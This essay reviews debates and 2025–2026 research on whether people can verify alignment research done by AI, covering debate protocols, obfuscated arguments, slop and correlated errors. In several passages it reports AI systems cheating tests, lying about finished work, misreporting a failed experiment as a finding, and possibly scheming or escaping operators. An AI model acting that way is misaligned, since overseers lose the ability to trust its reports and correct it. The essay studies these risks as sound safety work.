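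Wentworth also disputes the assumption of gradual progress, because he expects a sudden jump once AI systems take over the development of AI algorithms. Another commenter doubted, for reasons unrelated to verification, that there would be any useful period of delegation. This commenter argued that an AI able to drive research on its own could already deceive or escape its operators, and that escaping would usually serve it better than handing in fake research. Shah is more hopeful about that stage. In a separate discussion, he wrote that legible, faithful written reasoning, together with monitoring, would very likely keep the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully. He left open what would happen after that.

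### A single property that is hard to check

Several readers thought household goods were a bad example for Wentworth. One said they could tell whether a chair is comfortable, a water bottle is watertight or a pepper grinder grinds pepper, but could not make any of them. Another said that research into popular products mostly turns up clever features they had not known about. This reader added that anyone could find an improvement to almost anything with enough effort, but that a buyer has little time and just needs the purchase to make life better.

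Wentworth answered that over the years his neck had often become sore while he sat at a desk, because the chair, desk and screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle. He adjusted to the angle without noticing, and when the pain came later, it took some examination to find the cause. He agreed that a buyer can easily check some properties of a chair and can safely leave those to the manufacturer, but he said they seldom include everything the buyer cares about. The critic held that verification is still easier than generation in general, and that people would be in more danger from AI if the properties they can now check easily were hard to check.

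Xu put the objection more sharply, saying that the post shifted between a modest claim, that some properties are hard to verify, and a bold one, that most or all of the important ones are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the bold claim, because people cannot safely outsource a system's alignment if their survival depends on even one property that is hard to verify. His candidates were whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations as people's notions do. On reflection, he also endorsed a version of the bold claim. He reasoned that people can outsource whatever is easy to verify, which leaves the hard-to-verify properties as the main bottleneck.

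Suppose that a system is safe only if it has ten properties, and that after testing each one people can be 95% sure it holds. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

If the test for one property is so poor that people are left only 20% sure of it, the chance falls to

0.95^9 × 0.20 ≈ 13%.

Making the other nine tests perfect would raise that only to 20%, while raising the weak one to 50% would give about 32%. So in a case like this, Wentworth is right that the effort should go into the weak test.

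But the 20% depends on both what the test shows and how often systems have the property anyway, so it doesn't follow just from the property being hard to test. If training produced honest systems 95% of the time, people with no test for deception would still be 95% sure that a system was honest, and the total would go back to 60%. Wentworth's argument therefore also needs the premise that systems usually lack the property unless somebody checks for it.

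Xu answered partly along those lines, saying that strategic deception covers many behaviours and that people can detect some of them, which gives them evidence about whether a system is dangerous. Another commenter asked whether selecting against the detectable kinds would be enough to prevent the rest, and guessed that Xu would give this more than a 30% chance of working and Wentworth less than 5%. Xu was more pessimistic than that. He thought the chance was "pretty low" because current understanding is so poor, and that selecting for non-deceptive behaviour probably adds very little. He put more weight on the possibility that serious deception would not arise much. He also thought that catching simple cases would help developers learn that their training process tends to produce deceptive systems. They could then stop, change the process, or study how the simple forms work before they meet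 complicated ones.

The other commenter agreed that such selection could work up to some level of capability, but called it a terrifying bet because the evidence can look good until failure. The commenter gave the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that intelligent people considered an excellent investment until it collapsed. The commenter also doubted that developers who caught their systems deceiving them would stop, and thought it more likely than not that an AI company would willingly deploy many such systems. The two eventually roughly agreed on the odds that selection would work, but disagreed about whether companies would pause. The commenter took this as evidence against Wentworth's thesis that verification is the main difference between the two camps.

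### Choosing a refrigerator

One reader asked Wentworth whether he still believed that P ≠ NP. He said he did, but he gave P = NP a 10–15% chance, which he guessed was higher than most readers would give it. Another asked whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP. He replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, and his first example involved a refrigerator.

Suppose Wentworth wants the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. To put the problem in NP, he would have to write a formal test, built from simple logical operations, that some input can satisfy exactly when a given refrigerator is the best. He has no idea how to write one, even if the test could contain a perfect simulation of him, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he values and what he chooses. A mathematical proof from an AI that one model is the best would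 not help either, because he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

A commenter replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely defined computational task, and some of these are probably hard to verify because they need too much computing. The commenter's example was counting the ways to make a logical formula true. For "A or B" the answer is three, since the formula fails only when both are false. Trying every combination and counting the ones that work would give the answer for any formula, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Finding one combination that works shows only that the count is at least one. Nobody can describe even a slow method for judging refrigerators. If Wentworth could write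 down a quick formula for how good a refrigerator is, he could score each one and pick the best, so the problem would be in P.

This seems right, and it means neither side can rely on complexity theory. Christiano's supporters can't infer from NP that alignment work is easy to check, and Wentworth can't infer that it is hard to check from the fact that nobody has made it into a computational problem. Another commenter, who thought the appeal to complexity theory misguided, said that people have no idea how to verify a solution, whatever computing power they have. Computer scientists have found ways around a shortage of computing power. One reader mentioned probabilistically checkable proofs, which let a fast checker confirm answers to problems far harder than those in NP, but such methods work only once somebody has stated the question.

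Under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a commenter argued that "value alignment" is incoherent because what people actually pursue differs so much from the values they proclaim. If the commenter is right, the refrigerator question may have no answer, and the shopper would have a problem before trying to verify anything.

In Wentworth's other examples, unlike the refrigerator one, the question is clear but the evidence is missing. In one, a hundred workers each make a part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When it fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector cannot tell whether that part was to blame. In another, he reads a medical paper and cannot tell from the paper alone whether its result is correct. Testing the connector or having a second laboratory repeat the study would help. Some alignment questions are like this, and AI systems could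 help answer them by running experiments. Others, such as what a system should count as a human being in circumstances nobody has encountered, look more like the refrigerator example.

### Proofs and specifications

If vague questions are the problem, one remedy is to delegate only precise ones. A commenter suggested requiring an AI to supply a proof with its alignment work, and so expected theoretical research to be safer to delegate than empirical research. Another thought most technical research can be checked quickly, citing proofs and code with automated tests. An engineer with 45 years' experience disagreed and listed technologies such as zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, which had seemed good until people built and sold them and in some cases took decades to fail.

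The more hopeful commenter replied that alignment might not be like that. If its core is a difficult math problem, people could oversee a team of AI systems working on it as comfortably as a team working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory. The engineer hoped so, but had hardly ever seen a design behave as expected in the real world, and noted that the first decisive attempt to align a superintelligence has to work.

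A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That supports the commenter's hope of delegating mathematics of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about alignment. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century and a half on exactly what the proof had to establish, while nobody has written the corresponding statement for an aligned AI. Mathematicians could also fail any number of times, and the engineer did not expect people to have that chance with a superintelligence.

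Software lies somewhere between the two. In an example Wentworth had already given, a contractor sends him a large piece of C code, and he wants to know whether it works as he intended and is free of security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to prove both. But in practice, he wrote, stating what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still be very suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

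In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. Claude sometimes found and fixed bugs before completing the proofs. Such work used to be very slow. For example, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

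The results answer more of Wentworth's second question than his first. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. Almost everyone wants that from almost every program, so nobody has to work out what a particular customer wants. The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs, on inputs up to a set size, and a program with no memory errors can still send a customer's records to the wrong person.

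Whether code does what its user wants depends on the specification, the formal statement that the proof establishes. Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. A person can read these two conditions and see that they are enough for sorting. Nobody knows what the conditions are for Wentworth's example of an AI whose notion of "human" extends to new situations the way people's notion does. AI systems could propose some, and Christiano thought in 2022 that people can recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can find one. Someone would then have to judge each proposal without a proof checker.

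Another reply questioned whether reviewing even ordinary code is easier than writing it. Programmers can stick to techniques they understand when they write code, but reviewers have to understand whatever techniques others have used. A further commenter answered that a good reviewer who can't follow something will ask for a simpler version, much as Christiano had proposed to send back a program he could not work out. The danger is that a reviewer will feel sure and be wrong, but this commenter thought such cases rare, and survivable if the system around the code tolerates errors. That is a reasonable expectation for most software, but Wentworth is worried about mistakes that would kill everyone.

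### The dispute over curating the post

LessWrong curated the post, selecting it for wider attention. The curator praised its simplicity, thought it captured much of the difference between Wentworth and Christiano fairly accurately, and invited someone at the Alignment Research Center to respond. Xu wrote that he did not think the characterisation was accurate at all, but that he could not explain the disagreement well enough to be productive.

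Another reader objected to the curation and predicted that the post would not hold up over time. This reader wrote that its central claim could be interpreted in too many ways and that it never explained why work that is hard to verify should be hard to delegate. The reader also objected that the post discussed HCH, which was by then eight years old, but ignored more recent work, including experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. A separate comment said the post gave far too little evidence for its near-zero probability that Christiano was right. Wentworth replied that the post was not meant to convince people of that.

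Wentworth said his view was very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because it makes weak claims about a great many things, each of which would need its own investigation. One reader found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers, and another called the disagreement strong evidence that they do not. It is some evidence, at least about questions stated as loosely as this one. A more sceptical commenter noted that Wentworth and Christiano have both watched alignment researchers fail to agree for years. On this reading, they know equally well how human debate goes but disagree about how much better it would go with superhuman debaters.

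The curator conceded that choosing the post might have been a mistake, but gave at least a 35% chance that it will look like a pretty good pointer to where Christiano differs from others, if people are still alive in five years and understand his outlook much better. The site also reviews older posts each year to see which have lasted, and this one became eligible at the end of 2025.

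## Supervising AI-produced alignment research in 2025 and 2026

How good people have to be at checking depends on how they supervise the AI. If developers train a system on unaided human ratings, the raters have to reject nearly all of the bad work, because training rewards whatever gets past them. That is close to the strong claim that Leike doubted in 2022. Other methods use an AI to find flaws, so people only have to recognise a flaw when they are shown it, which Christiano thought was usually easy.

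The simplest of these methods is an AI-written critique. One model writes a proposal, another lists objections, and a person decides which objections are right. If the critic finds 90% of serious flaws and the person recognises 90% of those, together they catch 81%, even if the person would have found almost none alone. The person must also be able to dismiss bad objections, or a critic could get good work rejected by raising enough of them.

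### Debate and flaws nobody can find

Debate lets the other side answer. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and researchers have since developed several versions. One works like this:

1. A debater makes a claim, for instance that a safety test is reliable, and offers several subclaims that together imply it.
2. The opponent picks a subclaim that it says is false.
3. The first debater defends that subclaim with narrower ones, and the opponent picks again.
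4. When they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check, the judge decides who is right about it, and that debater wins.

If each claim rests on ten others and the argument goes five levels down, the bottom level has 100,000 statements, and the judge checks one of them. In HCH, people would have to work through the whole tree.

The honest debater should win because a false claim must rest on at least one false subclaim. An opponent who always picks a false subclaim will eventually lead the judge to a statement the judge can see is false. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this class is larger than NP. Debate also helps with claims that have no obvious proof to check, such as that a program has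 no security holes, because if there is a hole, the opponent only has to point to it.

A debater who plays perfectly finds the false step in an argument, but in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a real debater might not. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false, but neither side can tell which step is wrong. If one of 100 steps is flawed and the opponent picks one at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The judge can't just take the opponent's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of that length.

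This is the obfuscated arguments problem. It is separate from the question Christiano and Wentworth discussed in 2022, which was whether some flaws stay hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. People might immediately recognise any flaw they were shown and still fail to refute an obfuscated argument, because nobody can show them where the flaw is.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator doesn't have to name a false one and instead gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two continue from there. Faced with the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion gets only

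0.99^100 ≈ 37%,

so the prover has not established it. To do better, the prover would have to show which of the estimates are wrong, and a prover who can't find the flaw either has no way to do that.

The three researchers proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent if the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. A sound argument with 100 indispensable steps is not stable, since the same 99% estimates would undermine it too. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can tolerate small changes in these probabilities, such as one with several separate lines of evidence for the same point. It is an open question whether the important claims about alignment have such arguments. The judge also has to be right about the simple statements at the end.

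Some experimental results suggest that much of the benefit of debate-like methods so far comes from having more critiques rather than from the contest between debaters. The alignment researcher Jacob Pfau compared two ways to use extra samples from a critic. He found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the critique that most lowered the judge's score of the solution added very little, except on a coding benchmark when the rebuttals were also optimised. Debate-like methods still beat majority voting by about 20 percentage points, which surprised him.

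### Slop

Wentworth thinks AI is more likely to lead to catastrophe through slop than through scheming. Slop is output that looks good to its reviewers but is wrong in ways they don't notice. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) quotes Wentworth's scenario, in which a lab asks an early AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, receives an answer that looks fine, cannot verify it, and builds the superintelligence anyway. This later argument still relies on the view of verification Wentworth set out in June 2024.

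Demski found the scenario plausible partly because of his own attempts to use AI for mathematics. The models gave him proofs that looked convincing but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps, and the error took him longer to find when the model was newer. A colleague predicted that he would soon need a team of mathematicians to find the errors. Demski answered that he could ask for a machine-checkable version and treat the proof as a failure if the model could not produce one. That answer has held up well for mathematics, but it doesn't help with research that nobody can state as a theorem.

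One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, and it would never become a superintelligence. Demski replied that a lab can quickly test whether an idea improves a model now and discard the ones that don't, but it can't so easily test the long-term effects. That seems a good answer. If it's right, the slop that survives will be ideas that pass every short test and go wrong later.

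The commenter also objected that the slop hardly matters, because people may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it even if their AI systems say "I don't know" instead of giving a convincing wrong answer. Demski thought an honest "I don't know" would be much better, but conceded that his position depends on labs caring about the answer.

Wei Dai thought that honest mistakes by an AI that is trying could be more dangerous than a lack of effort, because people are less likely to notice them. An AI that doesn't try also cuts corners on easy tasks, where people can see it. On this view, making models better behaved could make people more willing to delegate without making the hard research any better.

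### Grading how an AI reaches its conclusions

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Josh Clymer took up the worry that people who don't know how to align powerful AI will train their systems to repeat their own bad ideas. He summarised this as "garbage-in, garbage-out". He granted that grading might be only slightly easier than doing the research. He noted that in 2021, people who followed Yudkowsky and Christiano's arguments about the speed of AI progress were confused about who was right, and that AI-written research might leave them just as confused.

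His answer was to grade how an AI investigates a question, so that graders don't need to know the right conclusion already. Developers would score agents on skills such as updating on evidence and identifying the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would train several agents under slightly different conditions. When deciding whether to deploy a model, they would ask this "parliament" of advisers to do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer.

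Clymer didn't expect this to work without testing. Developers could withhold training data from after 2020 and check whether the agents make superhuman forecasts or rediscover later results, including results in alignment. The agents would have to keep reporting honestly as the work became too hard for people to grade, so they must not be badly misaligned to begin with. He suggested they could also monitor each other and correct any drift. He set the standard that their conclusions should be better than the ones people would otherwise reach.

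The plan gives human graders an easier task than judging a finished solution to alignment. But the test on past research works best where later events have shown who was right. In the parts of alignment where researchers still disagree, an agent that rediscovers the accepted results may only have learned what the field finds convincing.

A commenter told Clymer that he had misread his critics, who used "slop" to mean subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work. The commenter had found that fixing subtle mistakes in AI-written mathematics took longer than starting from scratch. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle problems would find them "insofar as humans identify the subtle mistakes they make". The human graders' skill therefore still limits the training, unless the agents' habit of looking for mistakes generalises beyond those the graders can see. Another critic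 thought that agents might not be scheming and still not be reliably aligned, and saw no reason why a group of such agents would correct each other towards the goals their developers intended.

### Starting with work that experiments can check

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith examines many ways the project could fail. He also distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. People usually do both. A reader who trusts that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work can accept a paper on weaker checks, but may have much less reason to trust that an AI is doing the same. So a person who can evaluate human research well enough may not be able to do so when the same kind of research comes from an AI.

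Carlsmith therefore wants to start by automating the research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. People mostly have to check conceptual research by thinking about the arguments, which he considers a weak method. But automated experimenters could do a huge amount of work on better ways of checking it. They could test scalable oversight, meaning methods such as debate for supervising work that people can't judge unaided. They could also study how training generalises and improve the detection of scheming.

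Leike, by then at Anthropic, made a more optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*, written after the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He reported that Anthropic had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear test of success, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. He counted automated alignment research as one. But he thought that researchers had made progress measurable in many areas of the field. One measure, performance gap recovered, applies when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model:

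PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Here W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 84% and 90%, the method has recovered 24 of the 30 percentage points between W and C, or 80%. An AI can run experiments to raise this number, and people can check that it rose. But nobody can calculate C without correct labels, so the measure covers only questions whose answers people already have. Someone still has to judge whether a method that works on those questions will work on ones whose answers people don't have.

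Leike thought that people could read and understand alignment research by an AI at about human level, since alignment is their own field. Wentworth argued in 2023 from the opposite premise, that the people delegating don't understand alignment well enough to know what to ask for. Leike also said that decisions involving research taste take up only a small part of his team's time, so automating the rest would help enormously.

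The time saved could be large. If AI instantly does a fraction f of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, or five times as fast when f is 80% and ten times when it is 90%. Under Clymer's post, one commenter hoped for a gain of that size from AI systems that could run week-long experiments but had no interesting ideas. Another replied that this would not happen because such tasks are too small a part of the work of understanding intelligence. Even where it does happen, the share of time spent on judgment is a poor guide to how much depends on it. A researcher may spend a month on an experiment and an afternoon interpreting the results, and the mistake that matters may be in the interpretation.

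Pfau went further in his reply to Leike and argued that people can't separate the judgment from the rest of the work. An AI that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to flag, and a person can't check them all. So even the empirical research that Carlsmith wants to automate first contains conceptual judgments, although an experiment can expose some of the bad ones.

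### Errors that the researchers share

Pfau's other main concern was that AIs doing research would make the same mistakes as each other. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, but if the same model does every replication, it may repeat the same misjudgment.

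Pfau and Irving developed this with two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. People combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The paper assumes that the current agents are not scheming and examines how the assessment could still be badly wrong.

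One way is through mistakes in individual papers that reviewers don't catch. Another is that every paper is correct, allowing for its stated uncertainty, but people combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show the effect. If each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, all ten mislead with probability

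0.2^10 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

If the theory shared by all ten papers has a 5% chance of being false, and its failure would make them all misleading, the probability that all ten are misleading is at least 1 in 20. Someone could check each paper competently and still miss this. Christiano discussed correlated uncertainty in 2020, so people on his side of the argument had not overlooked it.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI:

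- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share errors.
- They can produce so much research that reviewers hurry and miss connections between papers.
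- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The paper reports that models current in spring 2026 still misbehaved on hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These failures are evidence that training has not made models reliably honest about their work. They are weaker evidence that models make errors people miss, since people caught these failures. The paper also predicts that AI-written research could contain more errors than human research after review.

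Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can solve the problem yet. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that need judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. This helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but they consider that unresolved. Someone must then combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle correlated answers well. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, where a single false step defeats the claim. In the example of the ten papers, an opponent may find no false step, only a shared assumption that makes the total less certain than it looks.

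An opponent could point out that assumption, and a judge might well understand the objection, so I don't think the example shows that critiques are useless here. But critiques would have to address the whole body of evidence as well as each paper in it.

### Tests on real research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to measure how much of its own work models can do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

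One failure resembles what Pfau described. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. The mistake is obvious to anyone who knows about the token limit, which fits Christiano's view that flaws are easy to recognize once someone has pointed them out. A reader who saw only the written finding might have believed it.

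In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Mistakes like the one in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment are a problem for any plan in which AI systems decide what people review. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent choose a few key papers for a safety assessment, which would make the evidence easier to combine but require people to trust the agent's choice. An agent that mistakes a flaw in an experiment for a key finding might choose the paper reporting it and leave out the one that exposes the flaw.

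Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, and its staff knew what good work looked like. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments closer to the disputed case. In one, an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers, and reviewers with AI help try to find them. In another, non-experts judge work that experts can already evaluate, so the experimenters can measure how much a method such as debate improves the non-experts' judgment.
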